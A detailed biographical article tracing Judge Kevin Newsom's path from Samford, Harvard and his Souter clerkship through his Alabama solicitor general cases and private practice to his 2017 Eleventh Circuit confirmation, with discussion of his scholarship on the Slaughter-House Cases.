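# Judge Kevin Newsom: His Career from Alabama Solicitor General to the Eleventh Circuit

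## Education, clerkships and first years of practice, 1990s to 2003

Kevin Christopher Newsom, a native of Birmingham, Alabama, has been a judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit since August 2017. Readers outside the law mostly know him from opinions in which he suggested that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. A federal court of appeals, or circuit court, reviews trial-court decisions in its region and must follow the Supreme Court; the Eleventh Circuit covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Before joining the court, Newsom worked as a law clerk and as Alabama's solicitor general. A law clerk, usually a recent graduate, works for a judge for about a year on research and draft opinions. A state solicitor general works in the attorney general's office and leads the state's appeals, including those in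 the US Supreme Court.

### Samford and Harvard

Newsom studied history and political science at Samford University in Birmingham and graduated summa cum laude with a BA in 1994. He finished first in his class, according to The Vetting Room, a blog that profiles nominees for federal judgeships. His CV, hosted by Harvard Law School, also lists the President's Cup, the university's honors program and a graduate fellowship from Phi Kappa Phi, an academic honor society.

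Halfway through college, Newsom had no idea what he wanted to do, he told the legal journalist David Lat in *The Great 'Concurrer'*, an August 2024 interview. Then he took a course in American constitutional history that assigned the Constitution, the Federalist Papers and Supreme Court decisions instead of summaries. Over the Christmas break of his junior year, he was flipping channels late at night when he came across a talk by the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar on incorporation, the theory that the Fourteenth Amendment makes the Bill of Rights binding on the states. Newsom says he decided in that moment to go to law school.

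Newsom graduated from Harvard Law School magna cum laude in 1997. He was an articles editor of the *Harvard Law Review* and a senior editor of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, and he lists the Federalist Society, the main network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, among his activities there. The Vetting Room, citing his Senate questionnaire, dates his membership from 1999, so he may have joined the student group first and the national body later. Virginia Law Weekly's *Finding Your Voice* reports that, speaking to students in 2018, he singled out the classes of Richard Fallon, who could make even the notoriously hard federal courts course clear. He also worked as a research assistant to Laurence Tribe, who was revising his constitutional law treatise.

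### Two clerkships and a law firm

Newsom clerked in Portland, Oregon, in 1997–98 for Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain of the Ninth Circuit, a prominent conservative whose clerks often went on to clerk at the Supreme Court. He then joined the Washington firm Covington & Burling, left in 2000 to clerk for Justice David Souter, and returned to the firm in 2001. Some online biographies date the Souter clerkship to 1998–99, but the Eleventh Circuit's *Hon. Kevin C. Newsom* and the Federal Judicial Center give 2000–01.

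On the National Constitution Center podcast *The Legacy of Justice Souter* (2025), recorded a week after Souter's death, Newsom described how the justice hired him as a clerk. Souter interviewed him in the spring of 1999 and later sent a handwritten note, which Newsom took for a polite rejection. At Covington, Newsom was meanwhile the most junior lawyer on two Supreme Court cases, one of them a contract claim by Exxon against the government. On a slow morning in late June 2000, he took a cab to the Court, heard the justices announce that Exxon had won, and returned to a message to call a man named Souter. He assumed it was from the clerk of the Court, whose surname sounded the same, but it was from the justice, who offered him the job. Souter had meant the note as "not this term," and when Newsom's name then appeared on the filings, he held the place open for more than a year. Before calling,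 Souter had asked the other justices whether he could hire a lawyer from a case they had just decided.

Supreme Court clerks serve for one annual term. They sift the thousands of petitions asking the Court to take a case, prepare their justice for argument and write first drafts of opinions. Souter heavily revised his clerks' drafts. Newsom remembers him cutting up the pages with scissors and taping them back together, and Jeannie Suk Gersen, a Harvard professor who clerked for Souter three years later, compared a clerk's draft to a memo that he could bounce ideas off. Souter put more weight on debating cases with his clerks. Newsom says Souter wanted to hear what a clerk thought, not a guess at what Souter thought, and promised that Newsom would know when it was time to stop pestering him.

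O'Scannlain and Souter were an unusual pair of judges to clerk for. Souter and two other justices wrote the joint opinion in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which preserved the core of the constitutional right to abortion, and conservatives came to see his appointment as a mistake never to repeat. Newsom jokes to Lat that he is the "unicorn" who went from O'Scannlain to Souter. He thinks he was a better clerk for Souter because he had practiced law for two years in between.

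The Vetting Room quotes Newsom calling his work for Souter a "dream job" and the justice "blindingly brilliant." In May 2025 he joined two podcast tributes within days of each other. The earlier was Amar's *A Judicious Life, Part 1* (2025), hosted by the scholar whose broadcast had sent him to law school. Speaking to the National Constitution Center, Newsom praised Souter's handling of *Atwater v. Lago Vista*, a case from Newsom's term as a clerk about a driver whom police arrested over a seatbelt violation. Souter studied the historical sources on warrantless arrest and based his ruling for the police on them. Tributes tend to be generous, but Newsom had described Souter's taste for disagreement to Lat in much the same words nine months earlier. Souter's decision to hire him also fits that description, since at the 1999 interview the two men had talked at length about a draft article in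 which Newsom attacked the constitutional doctrine on which *Casey* rested.

### "Setting Incorporationism Straight"

The *Yale Law Journal* published that article in January 2000, under the full title "Setting Incorporationism Straight: A Reinterpretation of the Slaughter-House Cases." It is about a hundred pages long. In *The Lost Compromise*, a reply from later that year, the law professor Bryan Wildenthal says Tribe told him that Newsom developed the thesis while working on the treatise.

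The Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the Constitution, at first restrained only the federal government. The Supreme Court held this in 1833, so a state could censor a newspaper without violating the First Amendment. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the Civil War, placed new limits on the states. Its Privileges or Immunities Clause forbids a state to abridge "the privileges or immunities of citizens of the United States" but does not list them. Its Due Process Clause forbids a state to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law.

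The Court first took up the question in the Slaughter-House Cases of 1873. Louisiana had banned slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans, except at a site run by a state-chartered company, where butchers could work if they paid a fee. Several butchers sued. Their lawyer, John Campbell, a former Supreme Court justice who had resigned to side with Alabama in the Civil War, argued that the law created an illegal monopoly and took away their freedom to follow a lawful trade (Fox 2002, *Re-readings and Misreadings*).

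Louisiana won, five to four. Justice Samuel Miller reasoned that Americans hold two citizenships, state and national, and that the clause protects only the privileges of the national one. Fundamental common-law freedoms, such as owning property and working at a trade, belonged to state citizenship, and the states remained responsible for protecting them. His examples of national privileges were travel to the seat of government, access to seaports, protection on the high seas, the use of navigable waters, habeas corpus, and the right to assemble peaceably and petition for redress of grievances.

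Most lawyers have read the decision as leaving the clause with no practical effect, since a clause that covers only rights already secured by the Constitution and federal law adds nothing. The later record fits that reading. According to Wildenthal, the Court relied on the clause to strike down a state law only once before 1999, and it soon overruled that case. In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), the Court used the clause to protect new residents' right to equal treatment in their new state. Two dissenters, Justice Clarence Thomas and Chief Justice William Rehnquist, said they were open to reconsidering what the clause meant. Newsom's article appeared in January 2000.

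He argued that Miller had never made the clause meaningless. The butchers' claim did not depend on any right in the Bill of Rights, so the Court decided nothing about incorporation. Miller offered his list of rights as examples, and two of them, assembly and petition, come from the First Amendment. Justice Joseph Bradley, in dissent, named many more Bill of Rights guarantees and said explicitly that they bound the states. Newsom took Miller's shorter list as a sign that the two men agreed that the Bill of Rights bound the states and disagreed only over whether the clause also protected common-law rights like the butchers' right to labor. He supported this with a long study of Miller's other opinions and judicial outlook. In Newsom's reading, Miller held a middle position, in which the Bill of Rights applied to the states but the states still defined ordinary civil rights.

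Fox calls this reading "intriguing but strained," and his best evidence is the contrast with Bradley. If Miller had agreed with Bradley about the Bill of Rights, he could have said so in a sentence. Instead, he included two First Amendment rights in a list that also covers seaports and navigable waters. Like most of the other rights on the list, those two may concern only a citizen's dealings with the national government. Fox also notes that Newsom wavers, writing at one point that the opinion "seems quite possibly to contemplate incorporation" and some pages later that it "acknowledged" the incorporation of many of the rights. The text supports only the more cautious version, because Miller left the question open and we can only guess whether he meant to answer yes.

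Wildenthal shared the article's incorporationist reading and credited Newsom with important new insights into Miller, but he thought Newsom had missed the best evidence for it. In congressional debates in 1873 and 1874, months after the decision, politicians of all parties, especially conservative Southern Democrats, took it to be compatible with applying the Bill of Rights to the states. Wildenthal also found support in the lawyers' briefs, which Newsom had cited without mentioning that some of them argued for incorporation. He rejected Newsom's attempt to extend the reading to later cases such as *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), arguing that the Court there undermined incorporation and then abandoned it with little reasoning. The idea was also older than Newsom had acknowledged, since Robert Palmer had defended it at length in 1984.

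Tribe had accepted the usual view in earlier editions of his treatise but switched to the incorporationist one, and he cited Newsom's article before it was in print. Amar had briefly dismissed the same reading in 1992.

### The attack on substantive due process

By 2000 the Supreme Court had long since applied nearly all of the Bill of Rights to the states through the Due Process Clause, so Fox asks what anyone would gain by moving the same rights to a different clause. Newsom's answer was based on his objection to substantive due process, the doctrine that the Constitution's due process clauses protect certain rights themselves as well as fair procedure. As a guarantee of procedure, the clause entitles a person to notice and a hearing before the state takes her house. The substantive doctrine also bars the state from doing some things to her even after a fair hearing. Courts have used it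 to protect rights that the Bill of Rights names, such as free speech, and others that it does not, such as the use of contraception and, until 2022, abortion.

Newsom called substantive due process "historically confused and semantically untenable." Borrowing from the scholar John Hart Ely, who had compared the phrase to "green pastel redness," he pointed out that the word after "due" is "process." He argued that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment did not believe in the doctrine, and that a court relying on such an implausible reading invites public disrespect for its rulings, including those that protect freedoms the text names. He argued that reviving the Privileges or Immunities Clause would give those freedoms a sounder basis.

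He also argued from the doctrine's history, writing that courts that invoke it should remember that "all roads lead first to *Roe*," then to *Lochner* and finally to *Dred Scott*. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) established the right to abortion, *Lochner v. New York* (1905) struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) denied that Black Americans could be citizens and protected slaveholders' property in the federal territories. Newsom said he was leaving the question of unnamed rights "for another day." The Vetting Room doubts that he left much of it open, since the sentence about *Roe* makes sense only if he thought the case was wrongly decided. Senators pressed him on the article in 2017.

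The argument from ancestry is the weakest. A doctrine may first appear in a terrible case and still be right, and scholars dispute the lineage. Schwartz (2025), in *An Ugly Common Ancestor*, contends that the lineage, as the conservative jurist Robert Bork drew it, has obscured another central element of the *Dred Scott* opinion, its reliance on a theory of enumerated powers. The textual argument is harder to answer, but Newsom did not weigh the drawbacks of switching clauses. The Due Process Clause protects any "person," while the Privileges or Immunities Clause protects only citizens. Fox warns that a switch could therefore strip immigrants, and perhaps corporations such as newspaper companies, of Bill of Rights protection against the states.

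Other critics think Newsom reads the clause too narrowly. Fox finds evidence that its framers meant it to cover natural rights beyond the Bill of Rights and expected Congress to help define them. Law & Liberty's *The Constitutional Political Economy of Carcass Disposal*, written after Newsom became a judge, rejects both his view that the clause covers only rights listed in the Constitution and his claim that Miller's opinion fits that view. Roosevelt (2011) suggests in *What If Slaughter-House Had Been Decided Differently?* that overruling the case today may have only modest practical effects, because other clauses already provide the rights the dissenters wanted.

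Newsom has not changed his mind. On the 2025 podcast he said that substantive due process "makes no sense," and he also criticized the tests that courts use to apply it, including the "history and tradition" test that many conservatives favor. He said these tests are subjective and give too much discretion to a judge who wants to impose his own will. He admitted that he had no simple solution, but said he would begin with the original understanding of the Privileges or Immunities Clause.

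Newsom had chosen Covington & Burling because he wanted to be a law professor and had heard that the firm's lawyers often went into teaching. After the Souter clerkship, he taught a seminar on the Fourteenth Amendment at Georgetown in the spring of 2002, but appellate work had begun to absorb him. The firm let its younger lawyers argue cases for clients who paid little or nothing, and Newsom argued a couple in the Third Circuit and one each in the Seventh and D.C. Circuits. So when Alabama's attorney general, William Pryor, needed a solicitor general at the end of 2003, he could hire someone with experience arguing appeals.

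## Arguing appeals for Alabama and at Bradley Arant, 2003 to 2017

Newsom became Alabama's solicitor general in December 2003, at 31, and held the post until June 2007. Accounts of his hiring give few details. The Vetting Room reports only that Pryor hired him, and Newsom recalls that he was still living in Washington when he was appointed. The two worked together for less than three months before Pryor became a judge on the Eleventh Circuit on February 20, 2004. Newsom spent most of his time in office under Pryor's successor, Troy King.

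Pryor had created the solicitor general's division to strengthen the defense of state laws, and Newsom was the second person to run it. Such offices have spread from a handful of states in the 1980s to 44 today, according to WilmerHale's *Michael Mongan and Kevin Gallagher Unpack the Rising Influence of State Solicitors* (2026). Mongan, a former California solicitor general, explains on Stanford Law School's podcast episode *The Growing Influence of State Solicitors General* that most state solicitors general manage a team of appellate lawyers. Newsom argued 18 cases himself, and later wrote about the growth of these offices in *The State Solicitor General Boom* (2013).

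The office also wrote amicus briefs, in which a non-party tries to inform the court. When Senator Dianne Feinstein asked Newsom in 2017 how he had chosen them, he wrote that the attorney general made the final decision, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nomination of Kevin Newsom to the U.S. Court of Appeals* (2017). In his recommendations, Newsom looked for cases that affected Alabama's institutional interests, usually as a current or likely future litigant, and in which the parties' own briefs might not fully protect those interests. He recalled that other states joined almost all of the briefs, and that most had the support of both Republican and Democratic attorneys general.

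### *Nelson v. Campbell*

Newsom's first Supreme Court case as Alabama's lead counsel was already pending when he became solicitor general. On December 1, 2003, the Court agreed to hear a case brought by David Nelson, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for a murder on New Year's Day 1978.

Alabama had switched from the electric chair to lethal injection in July 2002. Drug use had collapsed the surface veins in Nelson's arms, so an ordinary needle might not work. He and his lawyer raised the problem with the prison weeks before his scheduled execution on October 9, 2003. By his lawyer's account, officials first told him six days before the execution date that they planned a "cut-down," in which someone who might have no medical training would make a two-inch incision in his arm and cut through fat and muscle to reach a deeper vein. Alabama maintained that he had known since August that a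 cut-down was possible. Three days before the scheduled date, Nelson sued, claiming the procedure was cruel and unusual punishment and asking for an order against it and a stay of execution.

He sued under section 1983, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1871, which allows people to sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. Prisoners can use it to challenge the conditions of their imprisonment, including their medical care. A petition for habeas corpus challenges the legality of the imprisonment or sentence. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 limits each prisoner, with few exceptions, to one federal habeas petition. To bring a second one on new facts, a prisoner must show that he could not have discovered them earlier and that they would establish his innocence.

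Nelson had finished his first habeas case before Alabama adopted lethal injection, and the condition of his veins had nothing to do with his guilt. If his suit was really a habeas petition, no federal trial judge could consider it, however brutal the procedure. The district court and a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit treated it as one. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case to decide whether a court may relabel a prisoner's section 1983 complaint as a habeas petition.

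At the argument on March 29, 2004, Newsom faced Bryan Stevenson, the executive director of the Equal Justice Initiative in Montgomery. Souter, for whom Newsom had clerked three years earlier, was on the bench. The U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of *Nelson v. Campbell* (2004) does not name the questioners, but the lawyers' replies identify several of them.

Stevenson made his claim as narrow as he could. He told the justices that Nelson objected only to needless cutting by unqualified people, not to lethal injection or even to a line into a deep vein. He compared the cutting to any other abuse of a prisoner's medical care, and said a hollow needle with a wire inside could reach the vein through the skin. Justice Antonin Scalia found it hard to see how a complaint about a painful catheter differed from one about a painful drug, and the Court had been turning away the drug cases. Stevenson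 answered that some states' laws prescribe the drugs, so a ruling against the drugs might invalidate the sentence, but an execution did not require a cut-down. He accepted that a challenge to lethal injection itself belonged in habeas.

Newsom argued that lethal injection requires access to a vein, so a challenge to the means of access is a challenge to the execution itself and therefore to the sentence. He conceded that the words of section 1983 covered Nelson's claim. But the Court had held in *Preiser v. Rodriguez* (1973) that section 1983 must give way when a claim falls within the traditional scope of habeas, and Newsom read two later cases as placing challenges to a method of execution there. He also warned that a ruling for Nelson would lead to many more suits over execution procedures and undermine what Congress had tried to do in 1996. When Justice Anthony Kennedy suggested that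 Newsom was about to predict that the sky would fall, Newsom replied that it would "fall pretty hard."

Much of the questioning concerned prisoners with good claims. One justice imagined a state that announces, a week before an execution, that it will hang a man by his thumbs and whip him to death. Newsom said the man could go to the Alabama courts and then ask the Supreme Court for relief, but that no lower federal court could hear him. Stevenson denied that the state courts were open. He said Alabama also required new evidence of innocence for a late petition, and that its courts had refused to hear one prisoner's challenge to the electric chair even while the Supreme Court was considering the issue. Newsom offered to waive any procedural bar for Nelson, but that would not help later prisoners.

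Souter suggested that a claim that did not exist at the time of the first petition need not count as "second or successive." Newsom called this "slicing the bologna a little thin," because Congress had added the innocence requirement to limit claims based on new facts. The questioner, evidently still Souter, called Newsom's argument a stretch. Newsom said he was clearly not convincing the justice, who told him to convince the others.

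In the most damaging exchange, Newsom agreed that an inmate who was not facing execution could sue under section 1983 if prison staff performed the same cut-down on him. His argument therefore required the purpose of the cut to turn a civil rights claim into a habeas claim, and he admitted that he could not say precisely where to draw the line between the two. He also assured the Court that Alabama would first try lines through the skin at the thigh and the neck, and would cut only as a last resort. This made the dispute look smaller, but it also confirmed that the state might well be able to execute Nelson without a cut-down. Souter pointed out that calling the cut-down gratuitous did not challenge the legality of lethal injection.

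Newsom closed by offering a narrower rule, under which a suit would count as a habeas petition if the prisoner both challenged the procedure and sought a stay. The Court ruled unanimously against Alabama on May 24, 2004. Oyez's *Nelson v. Campbell* (2003) summarizes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion as holding that Nelson could bring his suit in the same way as a complaint about prison conditions, because it challenged only how the state would carry out the execution, not his conviction or sentence. O'Connor left open what should happen if the district court found the cut-down necessary.

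### *Hill v. McDonough* and the "switcheroo"

Two years later Newsom tried to keep courts from extending the ruling. Clarence Hill, on Florida's death row for killing a police officer, sued under section 1983 four days before his execution date. He claimed that the usual three-drug injection risked agonizing pain if the executioners got the dose wrong. Few prisoners would need a cut-down, but nearly everyone on death row could bring Hill's claim, because 37 of the 38 states with the death penalty used lethal injection. The Eleventh Circuit had again ruled that the suit was a forbidden second habeas petition.

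Newsom filed an amicus brief for 25 states on Florida's side. He argued that last-minute suits made it harder for states to carry out lawful sentences on time, and that allowing every kind of execution challenge under section 1983 would sacrifice the finality that the habeas statute protects. He cited Nelson's case as a warning. According to *It's All in the Execution*, an August 2006 ABA Journal article, Newsom said that Alabama had agreed before the Supreme Court argument to use a central line, the method Nelson had proposed, and that Stevenson had told the justices it was satisfactory. After winning, Nelson's lawyers amended their complaint to challenge the central line too, which Newsom's brief called a "switcheroo."

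Stevenson answered that Nelson had only ever said a *properly performed* central line might be acceptable, and that Alabama refused to explain in advance how it would perform one. He said the litigation would end when the state committed to a constitutional procedure, and he called the state's account of the district court proceedings "a gross mischaracterization."

The 2004 transcript partly supports each lawyer. Stevenson told the justices that if Alabama accepted a line through the skin, that was all Nelson had been seeking, but he immediately added that the state's assurances meant little until a court could enforce them. It is harder to judge from the outside whether Alabama then withheld the details. The trial judge, Myron Thompson, lost patience with Nelson's lawyers and told them to "cough up now or shut up." But he suggested that they amend the complaint when he could have dismissed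 it, so he at least seems to have thought the new objections deserved a hearing.

On June 12, 2006, the Court ruled unanimously for Hill. As in *Nelson*, it reasoned that he was challenging a protocol, not lethal injection itself. In the Court's opinion, Kennedy acknowledged the risk of stalling and told trial courts to apply a strong presumption against delaying an execution for claims that the prisoner could have brought earlier. He did not specify when a claim would be too late, which prosecutors had wanted to know.

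The Vetting Room points out that the feared delay did not happen for Hill, whom Florida executed that September after several more court rulings. But Hill's case is weak evidence about other prisoners, and Newsom had some evidence for his wider prediction. In *Nelson*, 30 states had warned that condemned prisoners would all start citing the decision, and Hill's lawyers acknowledged that they had modeled his complaint on Nelson's. Newsom told ABA Journal that the states would now assume that every execution would face a section 1983 challenge. He saw more hope in new legislation than in the courts.

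### Other cases for the state

*Roper v. Simmons* (2005) also concerned the death penalty. Newsom wrote an amicus brief for Alabama and other states defending the execution of offenders who were 16 or 17 at the time of the crime, but the Court held such executions unconstitutional. Afterwards he told NPR that there was "no real magic in the number 18," since some of the Court's reasoning applied equally to some 25-year-olds and did not apply to some 17-year-olds. Any age limit has this problem, so the disagreement was over whether the Court should draw the line or leave it to legislatures, as the states wanted.

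In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), Alabama and other states argued that US courts had no jurisdiction over foreign nationals' challenges to their detention at Guantánamo Bay, and that judges should hesitate to second-guess military decisions. The Court disagreed, six to three. Newsom's name was on the brief, but he was not the lead lawyer and did not recall actively helping to draft it. The case fits his stated test for amicus briefs less well than the others, because Alabama had no stake in Guantánamo comparable to its interest in defending its own death sentences.

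He also co-wrote a multistate brief in *McCreary County v. ACLU of Kentucky* (2005) defending displays of the Ten Commandments as an acknowledgment of religion's role in American life. The Court ruled against the county's displays in an opinion by Justice Souter. Senators criticized several of these briefs in 2017, and Newsom replied that they stated his client's views.

He did better in the Eleventh Circuit, where he was defending Alabama's own laws and practices. *Barbour v. Haley* (2006) was a class action by death row inmates who wanted the state to pay for lawyers at the post-conviction stage, which follows the ordinary appeal. Critics said Alabama left this work to nonprofit organizations, but Newsom told ABC News it was "just not true" that inmates were wandering through the system alone. The court had to decide only whether the federal Constitution guarantees a state-funded lawyer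 at that stage, and it held unanimously that existing precedent ruled out the claim.

*Williams v. Morgan* (2007) was a challenge to Alabama's ban on distributing sex toys. The Supreme Court had struck down a law against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), and the challengers argued that states could no longer ban something merely because they thought it immoral. Newsom defended the ban under the rational-basis test, the most lenient standard of review, which requires only that a law have some conceivable legitimate purpose. The Eleventh Circuit agreed that public morality was still such a purpose after *Lawrence*. The state's argument relied on existing doctrine, so Newsom did not need his own attack on substantive due process to win. The Vetting Room, whose author worked for the ACLU, opposing counsel in the case, noted in 2017 that the full Eleventh Circuit was about to reconsider the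 issue in a case from Georgia.

### Private practice and *Riley v. Kennedy*

Newsom left state service in June 2007 to become a partner at Bradley Arant Boult Cummings in Birmingham, where he chaired the appellate practice group for ten years. He continued to represent Alabama, including in *Riley v. Kennedy* (2008), a dispute over the Voting Rights Act that he argued for the state. The act then required Alabama and other places with a history of voting discrimination to get federal approval, or "preclearance," before changing their voting procedures.

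Alabama had replaced the governor's power to fill vacancies on the Mobile County Commission with special elections. The Alabama Supreme Court then held the new system invalid under the state constitution, and the state went back to appointments. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether going back was a "change." If the special elections were the existing practice, appointments took a vote away from the county's residents and needed approval. Alabama argued that an invalid law had never displaced the old practice, so there was nothing to preclear. The Court agreed, giving Newsom a seven-to-two win. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the election law had never truly taken effect. Souter, for whom Newsom had clerked, joined Justice John Paul Stevens in dissent.

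*Riley* was the last of his four arguments in the Supreme Court. The dates show that he argued the first three as solicitor general and *Riley* after leaving office, although Boney's *Eleventh Circuit welcomes Judge Kevin C. Newsom to his 'dream job'* places all four in his years as solicitor general. Harvard Law School's faculty page, *Kevin Newsom*, credits him with four "as a practicing lawyer" and nearly 40 in other appellate courts.

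| Case | Supreme Court term | Whom he argued for | His post |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jones v. R.R. Donnelley & Sons* | 2003–04 | Alabama, as amicus | Solicitor general |
| *Nelson v. Campbell* | 2003–04 | Alabama's prison officials | Solicitor general |
| *Jackson v. Birmingham Board of Education* | 2004–05 | Alabama, as amicus | Solicitor general |
| *Riley v. Kennedy* | 2007–08 | Alabama | Partner, Bradley Arant |

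*Jones* concerned the deadline for suing over race discrimination at work, and *Jackson* involved a coach who said his school board had punished him for complaining that it treated the girls' team unfairly. Both are easy to miss when counting Newsom's arguments because Alabama was not a party. The Court rarely lets an amicus other than the federal government argue, but Schweitzer (2019), in *The Modern History of State Attorneys Arguing as Amici Curiae*, found that it granted 29 of 44 requests from state attorneys between the 1996 and 2006 terms. It then became much stricter. Newsom made five such requests, and the Court granted two.

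Sources also differ on how many awards Newsom won from the National Association of Attorneys General for Supreme Court briefs. Boney counts four, while Newsom's CV, in Harvard Law School's *Kevin Christopher Newsom*, lists "Best Brief" awards for 2004, 2005 and 2007 without giving the number for each year. The two sources would agree if he won two awards in one of those years.

### *Caperton*, *Concepcion* and the rules committee

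One of the refused requests came in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), in which Newsom again represented Alabama from private practice. A coal company's chief executive had spent more than $3 million to help elect a justice to West Virginia's highest court, and the justice then took part in the company's appeal against a large jury verdict. In a brief for Alabama and other states, Newsom argued that the Due Process Clause did not require the justice to step aside, and that state legislatures and bar committees should generally set the rules for such cases. He predicted that a constitutional rule would be unworkable because "Caperton motions" would "fly fast and furious," and judges would have to let the parties gather evidence about the judges' campaigns and then weigh long lists of factors.

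The Court held, five to four, that due process required the justice to withdraw. Newsom acknowledged in 2017 that his prediction of a flood of motions seemed to have been wrong, and he could not recall one in any of his own cases. That prediction had been the brief's main practical objection, but its other argument, about who should write the rules, did not depend on it.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Newsom represented DRI, an association of defense lawyers. AT&T's customer contracts required private arbitration of disputes and barred class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together. California's courts refused to enforce such terms in many consumer contracts. Newsom argued that this conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act, which favors arbitration, because forcing class claims into arbitration would defeat its purpose. Courts can do little to correct an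 arbitrator's mistakes. That may be tolerable when the dispute is over one customer's bill, but a company facing thousands of claims at once could lose an enormous sum with almost no chance of appeal. The Court ruled for AT&T and made a similar point about the high stakes of class litigation. The weakness of the argument is that consumers have no real appeal from an arbitrator either, and without a class action many will not find a small claim worth bringing.

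Newsom returned to teaching part-time, with courses on the Supreme Court at Samford's Cumberland School of Law in 2009 and 2010 and at Vanderbilt in 2011. From 2014 he also sat on a committee that advised the US Chamber of Commerce's litigation arm on whether to file amicus briefs, mainly in state courts.

In 2011 the chief justice appointed Newsom to the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules, which helps draft the procedural rules for the federal courts of appeals, such as those on filing deadlines and the length of briefs. He was one of three members from private practice and served for six years, until he became a judge.

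## Nomination and confirmation, 2017

President Donald Trump nominated Newsom to the Eleventh Circuit on May 8, 2017, and the Senate confirmed him less than three months later. The seat had been empty for almost four years because Alabama's senators and the Obama administration could not agree on who should fill it.

### The vacancy and Abdul Kallon

In October 2013, Judge Joel Dubina took senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which a judge may keep hearing cases while the president fills the seat. Four of the Eleventh Circuit's twelve seats were open around that time. President Barack Obama filled three of them, according to The Vetting Room, but his administration could not agree with Alabama's Republican senators, Richard Shelby and Jeff Sessions, on a nominee for Dubina's seat.

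In February 2016 Obama nominated Abdul Kallon, a federal trial judge in northern Alabama. Shelby and Sessions had supported Kallon for the trial court in 2009, when the Senate confirmed him unanimously. This time they withheld their blue slips, the forms on which a nominee's home-state senators tell the Judiciary Committee whether they support the nomination. By custom the committee did not act without the slips, so Kallon never had a hearing.

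Kallon would have been the first African American from Alabama to sit on the Eleventh Circuit. People For the American Way, a liberal advocacy group, pointed out in a letter to the committee that no African American from Alabama had sat on the Fifth Circuit either, when it covered the state, and that Kallon was only the third African American to serve as a federal judge at any level in Alabama. The group wrote that Newsom's appointment would prolong this exclusion, "through no fault of his own."

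Sessions left the Senate in 2017 to become Trump's attorney general. His successor, Luther Strange, and Shelby both returned blue slips for Newsom. At the hearing, Dianne Feinstein, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Kallon would have been an excellent circuit judge but that she did not hold Newsom accountable for what the senators had done. In her *Opening Statement*, Feinstein (2017) was more concerned with protecting the blue-slip custom. Some Republicans had been suggesting that blue slips mattered less for circuit courts than for trial courts, and she replied that Newsom's presence at the hearing proved them wrong.

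Kallon and Newsom had been law partners at Bradley Arant. Feinstein asked Newsom whether he had any reason to doubt that Kallon was extremely well qualified for the circuit court. In his written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Newsom did not answer that question, saying he could not comment on the politics of Kallon's nomination. He graciously recalled that Kallon had contacted him to congratulate him when word spread in Birmingham that Newsom might be nominated.

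### The hearing and the critics

Newsom appeared at the hearing on June 14 with John Bush, a nominee to the Sixth Circuit, and Damien Schiff, a nominee to the Court of Federal Claims. Feinstein objected to considering two circuit nominees at once, which she believed had happened only three times in Obama's eight years. She thanked the chairman, Chuck Grassley, however, for waiting until the American Bar Association had rated both. The association unanimously rated Newsom "well qualified," its highest grade.

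Being considered alongside Bush and Schiff probably helped Newsom. Feinstein described the two men as prolific commentators whose strident opinions might make litigants doubt that they would get a fair hearing, but she did not include Newsom in that criticism.

Two days before the hearing, Alliance for Justice, a liberal group that campaigns on judicial nominations, published a report on Newsom's record. The group's president, Nan Aron, said it was up to him to answer questions about the death penalty, civil rights, people harmed by corporate wrongdoing and substantive due process, the doctrine he had attacked in the *Yale Law Journal*. In *Report Raises Questions Newsom Must Answer* (2017), she asked senators to press him on whether he would apply the law faithfully, but she did not call for his defeat.

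People For the American Way expressed "serious concerns" and asked for further examination. In its letter, the group mistakenly called Newsom a former attorney general of Alabama, but it also pointed to two articles he had written in his own name. In one, from 2004, he argued that Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally funded schools, did not let people sue over retaliation for asserting their rights under it. The Supreme Court decided otherwise in *Jackson v. Birmingham Board of Education*, in which Newsom argued for Alabama as an amicus. In the other, he criticized the Court's ruling in *Caperton*, the case about the West Virginia justice and the coal executive's campaign spending.

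On June 21 six Democrats sent him questions for the record, which a nominee answers in writing after the hearing. They were Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Coons, Dick Durbin, Mazie Hirono and Sheldon Whitehouse. Newsom wrote that he drafted the answers himself, shared them with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Policy and revised them after talking to its lawyers. The answers are careful, and many repeat the same few sentences.

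### Briefs for clients

Feinstein and Whitehouse asked about his briefs in *Rasul* (on the Guantánamo detainees), *Roper* (on the execution of juvenile offenders) and *Caperton*. Whitehouse also asked about *McCreary County* (on displays of the Ten Commandments). Newsom answered each time that the arguments reflected the views of Alabama and the states that had joined it, and should not be attributed to their lawyer. He cited the American Bar Association's model rule that representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's views.

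Lawyers of every political leaning rely on that rule, and unpopular clients would struggle to find representation without it. It applies less fully to Newsom's briefs than to those of a lawyer who is assigned his cases, because Newsom recommended which amicus briefs the state should file, although the attorney general made the final decision. The rule is even harder to apply to his *Caperton* article, which he wrote under his own name after the Court had ruled. He called the decision a "broadly-worded and seemingly open-ended federal constitutional sword" for litigants, so he seems to have shared at least some of his client's objections to a constitutional rule on when judges must step aside. The Title IX article is harder to read as evidence of his own views, because he published it while he was still the state's solicitor general.

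Newsom used the disclaimer only in four cases, all of which his side had lost. When Whitehouse asked about *Concepcion*, the arbitration case his side had won, he instead cited the Court's similar reasoning.

Feinstein and Whitehouse both quoted an NPR report that Newsom "regretted" the decision in *Roper*. Newsom replied that the word appeared to be NPR's. Feinstein also asked whether the decision had harmed Alabama. He said it had only in the sense that it set aside the legislature's judgment about some 16- and 17-year-old offenders, and he accepted that such judgments must give way when they conflict with the Constitution.

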